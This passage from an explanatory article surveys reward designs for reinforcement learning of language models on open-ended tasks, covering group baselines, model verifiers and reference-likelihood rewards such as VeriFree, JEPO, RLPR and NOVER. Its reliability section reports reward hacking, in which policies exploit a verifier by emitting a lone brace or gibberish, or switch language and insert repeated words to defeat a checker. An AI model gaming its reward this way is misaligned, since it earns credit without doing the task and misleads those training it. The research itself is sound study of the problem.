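# Rewarding open-ended reasoning without an answer checker: reference-likelihood, rubric and checklist rewards in reinforcement learning

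## Why open-ended tasks lack a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and code, the scoring procedure can be a short program that checks an answer against a key or runs a set of tests. Much of the early progress in reasoning came from these two subjects.

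No answer-checking program can grade a medical explanation or an essay, so researchers have looked for rewards that don't need one. One approach scores the model's reasoning by how probable that reasoning makes a known good answer. Another has a second language model grade the response against written criteria. Both approaches can push training in the wrong direction.

### From rewards to updates

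The policy is the model being trained. Its trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of responses from the policy, often 8 or 16, each with a trace and a final answer.

Because prompts differ in difficulty, the raw reward is a poor guide to how the policy should be updated. Full marks on a question that the policy always gets right, for example, carry no information. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt, to get the advantage. The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A well-chosen baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

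Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for a simple baseline, the average reward of the other responses in the group. This is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). With G responses and rewards r₁ to r_G:

RLOO advantage of response i = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

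GRPO advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Both methods avoid training a separate value model, often as large as the policy, which older methods use for the baseline. An example with groups of four shows how they differ.

| Rewards in the group | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00, then −0.33 three times | 1.73, then −0.58 three times |
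| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 twice, −0.67 twice | 1.00 twice, −1.00 twice |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | all 0 | all 0 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.01, then −0.003 three times | 1.73, then −0.58 three times |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that subtracting the group mean gives advantages proportional to RLOO's within each group, so only dividing by the standard deviation changes the training objective. That division gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

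In the third row, every answer in the group receives the same reward, so there is nothing to compare. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems. Graded rewards largely avoid this problem because they rarely tie. But the last row shows that under GRPO, a reward difference of one hundredth, which may be pure noise, produces the same advantages as the difference between right and wrong.

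### Answers that a program can check

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, rewards usually came from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a function that checks whether the final answer is correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then made the approach popular.

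The verifier needs a reference answer, which comes with the training question and counts as correct, and a way to compare the policy's answer with it. The comparison can fail even when answers are short. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reference answer of 8/5. A policy that answers 1.6 is correct, but a program that compares strings gives it zero. A programmer can add a rule for fractions, but other equivalent answers need more rules, such as 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, or 4.9 J and 4.9 N·m for the work done in pushing a box.

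*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used mathematics checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on a harder dataset and under 60% on general science questions. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve the problems whose answers are awkward to write down. *TinyV* (2025) traced most wrong rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation.

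Rejecting correct answers mostly slows training, though policies sometimes find unusual ways to avoid rejection. In an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the verifier rejected every answer in English, correct or not. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model kept using English but inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then continued to improve at the task.

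Longer answers pose a different problem, which more rules would not solve. For example, a question might ask whether a patient on a blood thinner can use ibuprofen, with a reference answer of two hundred words. A good response may order the facts differently, add a warning that the reference lacks and omit a detail that it includes. Such a response does not match the reference, and it is not simply right or wrong. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that healthcare answers vary in tone, completeness and relevance to safety.

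Checking the final answer doesn't help grade a proof. The prompt "Show that the square root of 2 is irrational" already states the conclusion, so the argument is what needs checking. A mechanical checker can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it certifies only the formal statement, and somebody still has to establish that this statement expresses the intended problem. A proof in ordinary prose must first be translated faithfully into a formal language before the checker can be used. Two excellent essays on the same prompt may have different theses and no sentences in common.

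### A language model as the checker

The first workaround kept the reference answer but replaced the rules with a language model. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 questions from the web, in subjects from physics to finance, each with a short, checkable answer. Using a large commercial model to judge whether millions of responses were equivalent to the references would have been too expensive, so they fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on judgments from Google's Gemini 2.0. This verifier takes the question, the reference and the policy's answer, writes out some reasoning and ends with true or false, and it accepts 4.9 N·m.

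The gain depends on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with rules and with a model verifier. The policies differed little on competition problems with mostly numerical answers, but differed greatly on problems whose answers are complicated mathematical expressions.

Zhou and colleagues list three drawbacks of using a model to verify answers: training depends on having a strong enough verifier, the verifier occupies memory throughout the run, and the policy can learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid set-up that runs a 1.5-billion-parameter model only when the rules reject an answer. Training took 25.7% longer, and average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

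Using a model verifier instead of a rule checker also changes the direction of the errors. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. A model verifier also still checks whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, which makes sense for a quantity in joules but much less for advice about ibuprofen.

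### Rewards without an answer check

Reference-likelihood rewards use a reference answer without checking the policy's own answer against it. The policy writes a reasoning trace, the trainer appends the reference answer, and the reward depends on the probability a model assigns to that answer after the trace. The trainer therefore doesn't have to determine whether, for example, 1.6 equals 8/5, but every training question needs a good reference answer. VeriFree, by Zhou and colleagues, is an early example of this method.

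Rubric rewards need written criteria and a judge. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assess another model's response. The simplest kind gives one overall score, say from 1 to 10. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object that such a score combines many aspects of quality into one coarse signal. A rubric splits the judgment into explicit criteria that the judge can assess separately, such as whether the response mentions the risk of bleeding and whether it tells the patient to ask a doctor. Gunjal and colleagues turned such lists into rewards for medicine and science. A reference answer can help in writing the criteria, but the judge can grade without one.

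Researchers use "verifier-free" loosely. Zhou and colleagues apply it to a reward that relies on a reference answer. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, apply it to VIGOR, which uses neither a reference nor a judge and favours responses that produce small gradients in the policy itself. Rewards of this second kind, including those based on the model's own confidence, contain no outside standard of quality and belong to neither family.

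### Reliability, exploitability and reward hacking

With any reward that only approximates quality, optimisation can keep raising the reward while quality falls. Researchers met this problem before RLVR existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy and gold scores rose together at first, but then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

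For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with the curve

gold score = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from its starting point. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and the curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

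These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the "truth" was itself a model, but newer work supports the basic finding. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the KL divergence a proxy can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that law, ten times as much data adds about 2.3 units of divergence. The paper's experiments selected or reweighted samples and did not include full reinforcement learning runs.

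Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors or gaps in the reward function, while its work does not improve or gets worse. Because of this, a reward's reliability and exploitability need to be measured separately. Reliability is how well the reward ranks responses by quality before any policy has trained against it. Exploitability is how far training can raise the reward without raising quality.

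Huang and colleagues showed that the first can improve while the second gets worse. They fine-tuned a small reasoning model to verify answers and used both the original and fine-tuned versions in training. They also tried xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted. Both cover only answers that a rule checker had already rejected.

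| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Accepts an empty symbol such as "{" | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model, as released | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | No hacking seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | Hacked after about 450 steps |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | No hacking seen |

The fine-tuned verifier did better than the original on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training steps, the reward it gave rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, used as an independent check, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character or long stretches of gibberish. Even its best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.3 when training used the original verifier.

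A test on fixed answers misses this because it covers only what policies already tend to write. Suppose a policy produces a lone "{" once in ten thousand responses. A test set of 2,000 answers will probably contain none, but a training run that samples 1,000 responses at each step will produce one about every ten steps. If the verifier accepts it on a hard prompt where the other three attempts fail, GRPO gives it the advantage of 1.73 from the first row of the earlier table. The policy then produces the symbol more often and earns more reward.

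Random errors create no such feedback, because the policy cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Not every model tolerates this kind of noise, however, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. They compare this with a verifier that was deliberately given one flaw, so that it tended to accept responses containing the word "python". The policy trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks, against 85.6% with a sound verifier.

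The unmodified model in the table accepted an empty symbol almost a quarter of the time, but the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter policy was too weak to do so. If they are right, a reward that held up with one policy may fail with a stronger one.

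## Computing a reward from the likelihood of a reference answer

*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates reference-likelihood rewards with a school problem in which a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The reference answer is 3. In one reasoning trace, half of two is correctly worked out as one, for a total of three bolts. In another, the robe is wrongly taken to need two bolts of each colour, for a total of four. If the trainer appends "The answer is 3" to both traces, the model gives those words a higher probability after the correct trace, and that probability can serve as the reward.

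This works only if reasoning makes correct answers more probable. The same paper tested this with three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Correct answers were much more probable after a reasoning trace than directly after the question.

### From a trace to an update

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The policy reads a question and writes a group of reasoning traces (eight in VeriFree).
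2. The trainer cuts each text at the point where the answer begins.
3. The trainer inserts the reference answer there, in place of any answer the policy has written.
4. A model, usually the policy itself, processes the question, trace and reference in one forward pass.
5. For every token of the reference (a token is a word or a piece of one), the trainer reads off the probability that the model gave it, considering all the text before it.
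6. A formula combines these probabilities into one reward for the trace.
7. The trainer turns the group's rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

Scoring a reference answer takes little compute. A language model writes slowly because it has to choose each token before it can start on the next, but the reference answer's tokens are already known, so the model can compute all their probabilities at once. In *NOVER* (2025), one of the methods described below, computing the rewards took about 5% of training time, and sampling took most of the rest. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), who put most of these rewards into a common notation in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, add that the policy doesn't need to write an answer.

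Cutting the text takes some care because models process tokens, not letters. VeriFree prompts the policy to put its answer inside `<answer>` tags. Cutting right after the opening tag can make the policy train on token sequences it would not have sampled, because the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may merge the tag's `>` with the next character. The `>` can then belong to one token before the policy's own answer and to a different one before the reference answer.

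Zhou and colleagues therefore cut one character earlier, between the final "r" and the bracket. No token in the standard vocabularies contains an "r" followed by a closing bracket, so a token always ends there and sampling can stop at that point. When they cut by text instead, training became unstable on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A new special token would also mark the boundary, but the base model would never have seen it in pretraining. Kwiatkowski and colleagues adopted the earlier cut for their Llama and Qwen models.

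The methods differ mainly in step 6. To compare them, suppose that three traces for the same question give a three-token reference these probabilities:

| Trace | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Rows B and C reproduce an example from *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025). They differ only in the first token, which is improbable after either trace.

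### The probability of the whole answer

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability that the policy would write the entire reference after the trace, which is 0.648 for A, 0.0315 for B and 0.0063 for C. VeriFree uses this probability as its reward, and Zhou and colleagues justify this reward by deriving it from the ordinary 0/1 reward.

Let x be the question, z the trace, y the policy's own answer and a the reference answer, and let π(y | x, z) be the probability that the policy writes y after x and z. Suppose that exactly one string is correct, so the verifier gives 1 if y = a and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of a trace is then an average over every answer that could follow it:

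expected reward of z = sum over all y of π(y | x, z) × (1 if y = a, otherwise 0)

Every term in the sum is zero except the one where y = a, which leaves

expected reward of z = π(a | x, z)

This is VeriFree's reward. In expectation, training on it maximises the same objective as training with an exact-match verifier.

What changes is the noise. Suppose the policy has written trace A. A verifier needs a sampled answer, and its reward is 1 with probability 0.648 and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.48. VeriFree's reward for the same trace is 0.648 every time. The proof for the full gradient uses the law of total variance:

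variance with a verifier = average variance from sampling the answer + variance of VeriFree

Sampling the answer cannot reduce variance, so VeriFree's gradient estimate is never noisier than the estimate that samples it. This is an example of Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be computed exactly. The noise from sampling the traces remains. Zhou and colleagues prove the variance result for single samples without a baseline, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, prove it for updates that use the leave-one-out baseline.

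The gradient of the VeriFree objective has two terms:

gradient = average over traces of π(a | x, z) × [∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a | x, z)]

Here ∇log π(z | x) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the trace more probable. This reasoning term is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the probability of the reference as the reward. The answer term makes the reference more probable after the trace. It is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with each example weighted by how probable the answer already was.

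VeriFree subtracts the leave-one-out baseline only in the reasoning term. This does not bias the term, because the policy samples the traces and ∇log π(z | x) averages to zero over them. A baseline would bias the answer term, whose gradient need not average to zero because the reference answer comes from the dataset. For trace B, the reasoning term therefore has weight −0.296, which makes the trace less probable, while the answer term has weight +0.0315, which slightly raises the probability of the reference answer.

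The equivalence with a verifier holds only when there is one correct string. If the reference is 8/5 and the policy, after a flawless trace, writes 8/5 half the time and 1.6 the other half, a verifier that accepts both forms gives an expected reward of 1, but VeriFree gives 0.5. The answer term gradually corrects this by making the policy more likely to write fractions. Until then, a trace that works in decimals will tend to score lower than an equally good one that works in fractions.

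Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent strings would solve the problem, but Tang and colleagues point out that listing them takes a lot of work and may be impossible. Zhou and colleagues tried a partial version on mathematics problems, adding other correct answers that a stronger model had found, and saw slight improvements. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) brings the policy's own answer back into the calculation. Its reward is the expected probability of generating the reference given the policy's answer, so an answer that matches the reference in meaning but not wording can still earn credit.

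### Taking the logarithm

The other main choice is the logarithm of the same probability. It comes from the SFT objective, which maximises the log-probability of the reference answer. When the policy reasons first, the probability of the reference is an average over all the traces it might write, and the objective becomes the logarithm of that average. This objective is hard to maximise directly because sampled traces can't give an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

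Jensen's inequality provides a substitute. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the average of several logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

log(average of π(a | x, z)) ≥ average of log π(a | x, z)

The right-hand side is the average of log π(a | x, z) over traces. The trainer can compute this logarithm for each trace, so reinforcement learning can maximise the average by using it as the reward. Raising this lower bound tends to raise the objective, though the two can be far apart. In the example, the average probability is 0.2286 and its natural logarithm is −1.48, while the average of the three logarithms is −2.99. The two sides are equal only when every trace makes the reference equally probable.

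The change from probability to logarithm also changes the answer term. Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove a general rule for any reward R that depends on the policy's own probabilities:

gradient = average over traces of [(R − baseline) × ∇log π(z | x) + ∇R]

If R is the probability, ∇R equals π(a | x, z) × ∇log π(a | x, z), which is VeriFree's weighted answer term. If R is the log-probability, ∇R is ∇log π(a | x, z), with a weight of 1 after every trace. Without a trace, only this term would remain, and the method would reduce to SFT.

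Zhou and colleagues suspect that the answer term's constant weight weakens the connection between reasoning and answer. Suppose a trace concludes that seven apples are left, and the reference answer is 6. The log-probability reward makes this trace less likely, but its answer term also trains the policy, at full weight, to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7. VeriFree's answer term would have almost no weight here, because "6" is improbable after such a trace.

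Chen, Feng and colleagues had used the log-probability reward in 2024, in a method called LaTRO. They began with a separate "reasoner" model that proposes traces, and then let the policy fill that role itself. Their version of the bound includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

LaTRO reward = log π(a | x, z) − β log[π(z | x) / π₀(z | x)]

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a leave-one-out baseline turns the rewards into advantages. Tang and colleagues later showed that, with such a penalty and β equal to 1, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the reference in a set-up where the frozen starting model writes the trace and the trained policy writes only the answer.

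Their own method, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), tightens the original bound by averaging over several traces before taking the logarithm. For a group of G traces that give the reference the probabilities π₁ to π_G:

JEPO group reward = log[(π₁ + … + π_G) / G]

With one trace, this is the ordinary log-probability reward. Each additional trace moves the expected value closer to the true objective or leaves it equally close. The group shares one reward, so a trace's advantage is the group reward minus the reward recomputed without that trace.

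In the example, leaving out trace A lowers the average probability from 0.2286 to 0.0189, which gives A an advantage of 2.49. Leaving out B or C raises the average, which gives them advantages of −0.36 and −0.40. The single-trace log reward would give B −0.71 and C −3.12. Under JEPO's formula, one good trace is enough for the group to score well, so it matters little how bad the others are.

Averaging first also weakens the objection about the apples, which Zhou and colleagues directed at the single-trace version. JEPO's answer term weights each trace by its share of the total probability. Trace A gets 94.5% of the weight, B 4.6% and C 0.9%, so the policy learns to write the reference mainly after the trace that leads to it. But the weights always add up to 1, so if every trace in the group is bad, the policy still trains at full strength on an answer that none of them supports.

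Tang and colleagues needed several adjustments to make JEPO work well. They divide the advantages by their standard deviation and limit the result to between −1 and 1, because log-probabilities vary far more widely than 0/1 rewards. They give the answer term a weight of at most 0.01 for short answers and about 1 for longer ones such as proofs. They separately penalize badly formatted responses by 10.

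They also advise against dividing the log-probability by the length of the reference. With the plain log reward, all traces for a question share one reference, so the division changes only how much each question counts relative to the others. In JEPO the division would come before the average over traces, so it would also change how the traces compare with one another.

### Averaging over tokens

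Yu and colleagues object that a single improbable token can dominate the product. A token probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001 multiplies the reward by ten, though the difference may reflect nothing more than a synonym. Long references are also more likely to contain at least one such token. RLPR therefore uses the mean of the token probabilities:

RLPR score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens in the reference. The scores of the three traces are 0.867, 0.550 and 0.537. The mean no longer equals the chance of writing the whole reference. It is the expected share of tokens that the policy would get right if it guessed each one after seeing the correct ones before it.

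Some references are easy to guess without any reasoning, perhaps because the question gives most of the wording away. RLPR corrects for this by scoring the reference once more directly after the question, with no trace, and subtracting that baseline:

RLPR reward = score with the trace − score without it, limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the score without a trace is 0.60, A earns 0.267, while B and C both fall below the baseline and earn 0.

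Subtracting the baseline has no effect by itself when advantages are relative to the group, because every trace for a question has the same baseline and it cancels when the trainer subtracts the group mean. *NOVER* includes a similar proof for a reward that measures relative improvement over the no-reasoning baseline, showing that the advantages after GRPO's normalisation are identical with and without the baseline. The effect in RLPR must therefore come from clipping the reward at zero, which gives the same reward to all traces that fail to help. This effect seems real, since leaving out the correction lowered scores by between 2 and 3 points on two benchmarks.

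The last component of RLPR is a filter for questions whose traces all earn nearly the same reward. With 0/1 rewards, trainers often discard exact ties. Yu and colleagues look instead at the spread of rewards within the group. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, write the rule as follows:

keep the group if its standard deviation > β × moving average of the groups' standard deviations

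RLPR sets β to 0.5. The average gives more weight to recent groups, so the threshold adjusts as the rewards change during training. The filter can remove groups with rewards such as 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, whose tiny differences GRPO inflates. It also removes any question where no trace beats the no-reasoning baseline, because all the rewards are then 0. Kao and colleagues point out that filtering saves no sampling, because the policy has already written the traces before the trainer discards them.

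In RLPR, Yu and colleagues treat the reward as a fixed number, which amounts to dropping ∇R from the general rule, so the update has no answer term. They apply the update to everything the policy wrote, including its own answer. The reward does not depend on that answer, so the updates to the answer tokens average out to zero. The policy learns to write traces that make the reference probable, but it never trains on the reference directly.

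### Ranking the traces

NOVER starts from perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. For the three traces it would be 1.16, 3.17 and 5.41. NOVER also adjusts for the length of the trace:

reasoning perplexity = exp(−log π(a | x, z) / (T × N))

N = 1 + log(number of tokens in the trace)

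If each trace is 100 tokens long, N is about 5.6 and the three values fall to 1.03, 1.23 and 1.35. When two traces make the reference equally probable, the longer one gets a lower perplexity because N grows with length.

The perplexities do not enter the reward directly. Improvements in perplexity varied so much from one question to another that training became unstable, so NOVER ranks the traces in each group and rewards the rank. One version gives 1 to the best trace and 0 to all others, for tasks with an objectively correct answer. The other, for open-ended tasks, spreads the rewards evenly:

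rank reward = (number of valid traces − rank + 1) / number of valid traces

A, B and C then receive rewards of 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The size of the differences no longer matters, which protects the update from extreme values but also makes trivial differences count as much as large ones.

An example from the paper shows how close the perplexities can be. The question is how the body gets rid of excess cholesterol, and the reference notes that fibre can help prevent its digestion. The better response, which explains that fibre binds bile acids and increases their excretion, has a perplexity of 1.406. Another response, which wrongly reasons that fibre reduces the amount of cholesterol excreted, has a perplexity of 1.516. In a group of two, the better response would earn a reward of 1 and the other would earn 0.5.

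NOVER also gives each trace an efficiency reward, equal to the share of other traces in the group that are both longer and higher in perplexity. Suppose A has 100 tokens, B has 150 and C has 80. A gets 0.5 because it is shorter than B and has lower perplexity, but is longer than C. B gets nothing because it is the longest, and C gets nothing because its perplexity is no lower than A's or B's. A third reward is for formatting, and a response in the wrong format gets neither the rank reward nor the efficiency reward.

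The method also differs in which model does the scoring. VeriFree, JEPO and RLPR use the current policy, so the standard of measurement changes with every update. A frozen copy of the starting model would be stable, but it would drift out of step with the policy as training went on. NOVER uses a proxy that follows the policy slowly. Both start from the same model, and every 100 steps the trainer moves the proxy a tenth of the way towards the policy:

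new proxy = 0.9 × old proxy + 0.1 × policy

At this rate, the starting model still makes up about half of the proxy after 650 steps. The proxy needs little extra memory because NOVER trains only a small set of added parameters, about 0.4% of the model, and the policy and proxy share the rest.

### Weak traces and long answers

The table below shows each reward applied to the three traces. The last column gives the gap between the advantages of B and C as a share of the gap between A and C. The RLPR row uses the score before the baseline correction.

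| Reward | Rewards of A, B, C | Leave-one-out advantages of A, B, C | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (VeriFree) | 0.648, 0.0315, 0.0063 | 0.629, −0.296, −0.333 | 4% |
| Logarithm | −0.43, −3.46, −5.07 | 3.83, −0.71, −3.12 | 35% |
| Logarithm of the group average (JEPO) | −1.48 for the group | 2.49, −0.36, −0.40 | 1% |
| Mean (RLPR) | 0.867, 0.550, 0.537 | 0.323, −0.152, −0.172 | 4% |
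| Rank (NOVER) | 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 50% |

The plain logarithm clearly separates the two weak traces, B and C. The rank also separates them, but it would do so however small the difference was. The product and the mean give B and C almost the same value.

This is a little surprising, because Yu and colleagues chose B and C to show that the product exaggerates small differences. The product for B is five times the product for C, but advantages depend on differences, not ratios, and the difference of 0.025 is small next to A's 0.648. Their objection fits the geometric mean better, and their formula does define the sequence likelihood as a geometric mean. The geometric means for A, B and C are 0.865, 0.316 and 0.185, so the gap between B and C is 19% of the gap between A and C.

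Whether the two traces should get different rewards depends on the first token. If it is a filler word that the policy would have replaced with a synonym, the difference is noise, and the logarithm amplifies it. If it names the correct drug, trace B makes the right answer five times as probable, and a policy that rarely succeeds needs to learn from such progress.

On long answers the product fails altogether. Take a reference of 200 tokens and two traces, one that gives every token a probability of 0.80 and a better one that gives 0.82:

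| Reward | Weaker trace | Better trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Logarithm | −44.6 | −39.7 | 4.9 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The better trace makes the reference about 140 times as probable, but the difference in reward is practically zero. VeriFree's answer term is also negligible because it has the same tiny weight. In a batch that also contains short questions, with advantages around 0.6, the long one has practically no influence on the update. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could in principle restore the scale of the advantages, but implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant is far larger than 10⁻¹⁸.

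More precise arithmetic would not help either, because the product is the expected reward of an exact-match verifier, and a policy that has to reproduce 200 tokens word for word will almost always fail. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only questions whose references have fewer than seven tokens, which left about 61,000 questions.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so small improvements accumulate over the answer. Raising each token's probability from 0.80 to 0.82 increases the reward by 4.9 on a 200-token reference but only 0.07 on a three-token one, so long answers can dominate a batch. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore also test a version that divides by the length of the reference, which makes the increase 0.025 in both cases. With the mean token probability as the reward, the increase is 0.02 at any length, but in a 200-token answer a single decisive token,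 such as the "not" in "do not take ibuprofen", can change the reward by at most 0.005.

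## What likelihood rewards achieve on short and long answers

Likelihood rewards work well when the reference answers are short. Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3 base models of three sizes on their 61,000 short-answer questions on many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with the verifier from *General-Reasoner*. They tested the trained models on two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

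| Model size (parameters) | MMLU-Pro: before training | Model verifier | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: before training | Model verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matches the verifier on the smallest model and leads by about a point on the largest, without keeping a second model in memory. Its 8-billion-parameter model also slightly beat Qwen's release of that size in thinking mode on MMLU-Pro (67.2 against 66.9), and its responses were a fifth as long. When Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data, scores on mathematics benchmarks still rose.

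A one-point lead is weak evidence that VeriFree is the better reward. The tables don't show how much scores vary across repeated runs, and Zhou and colleagues ran the verifier baseline themselves. The baseline's reward also subtracted 0.5 for bad formatting and up to another 0.5 for an answer whose length differed from the reference, so the two runs differed in more than the source of the reward.

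### Rivals and reruns

Yu and colleagues trained RLPR on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from the same collection, with no limit on answer length. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, four general and three mathematical. The rule verifier in the table below is their own baseline.

| Starting model | Before training | Rule verifier | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, 2 billion | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
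| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

On the Qwen model, *General-Reasoner*, with its trained verifier, averaged 52.0 and VeriFree averaged 49.4. The simple rule verifier did better than the trained one, and RLPR beat the rule verifier by one point. Some of the improvement also came from the choice of training questions. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a rule verifier scored 50.6 after training on mathematics questions and 54.9 after training on the general ones. Switching to RLPR's reward raised the score to 56.5.

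Yu and colleagues also checked the reward against human labels. On 50 general questions, the mean token probability ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the trained verifier and 61% for the rules. Part of this gap arises because the measure counts ties as half, and a verifier that outputs only right or wrong produces many ties.

Yu and colleagues obtained the 49.4 for VeriFree by rerunning it, because Zhou and colleagues had published results only for Qwen3. They used the official code and kept the better of two prompts. Even so, the 4.2-point gap is between two complete recipes, which differ in data and filtering as well as reward formula.

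A test within RLPR better isolates the effect of the formula. Replacing the mean token probability with the likelihood of the whole sequence cut the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 33.5, and on Minerva from 56.5 to 34.2. Both of the lower scores are below those of the untrained model. But RLPR's training set included long answers, which Zhou and colleagues had deliberately excluded for VeriFree, so the test is weak evidence of how VeriFree performs on the data it was designed for.

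Yu and colleagues also report that VeriFree is sensitive to the prompt. On a 3-billion-parameter model, its score was 8 points lower with one of three prompts, while RLPR's hardly changed. That prompt was VeriFree's own, which had worked better in the rerun on the larger model.

Small leads are even less reliable when the scores come from different papers. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same method gets different scores from different evaluation graders. Two papers compared *General-Reasoner* with SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained with rule-based rewards, on MMLU-Pro. Zhou and colleagues found *General-Reasoner* ahead by 7.5 points (58.7 to 51.2), while Yu and colleagues found it ahead by 1.3 (55.4 to 54.1). Yu and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000 questions, so sampling alone gives each of their scores a standard error of about 1.6 points.

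### One comparison on mathematics

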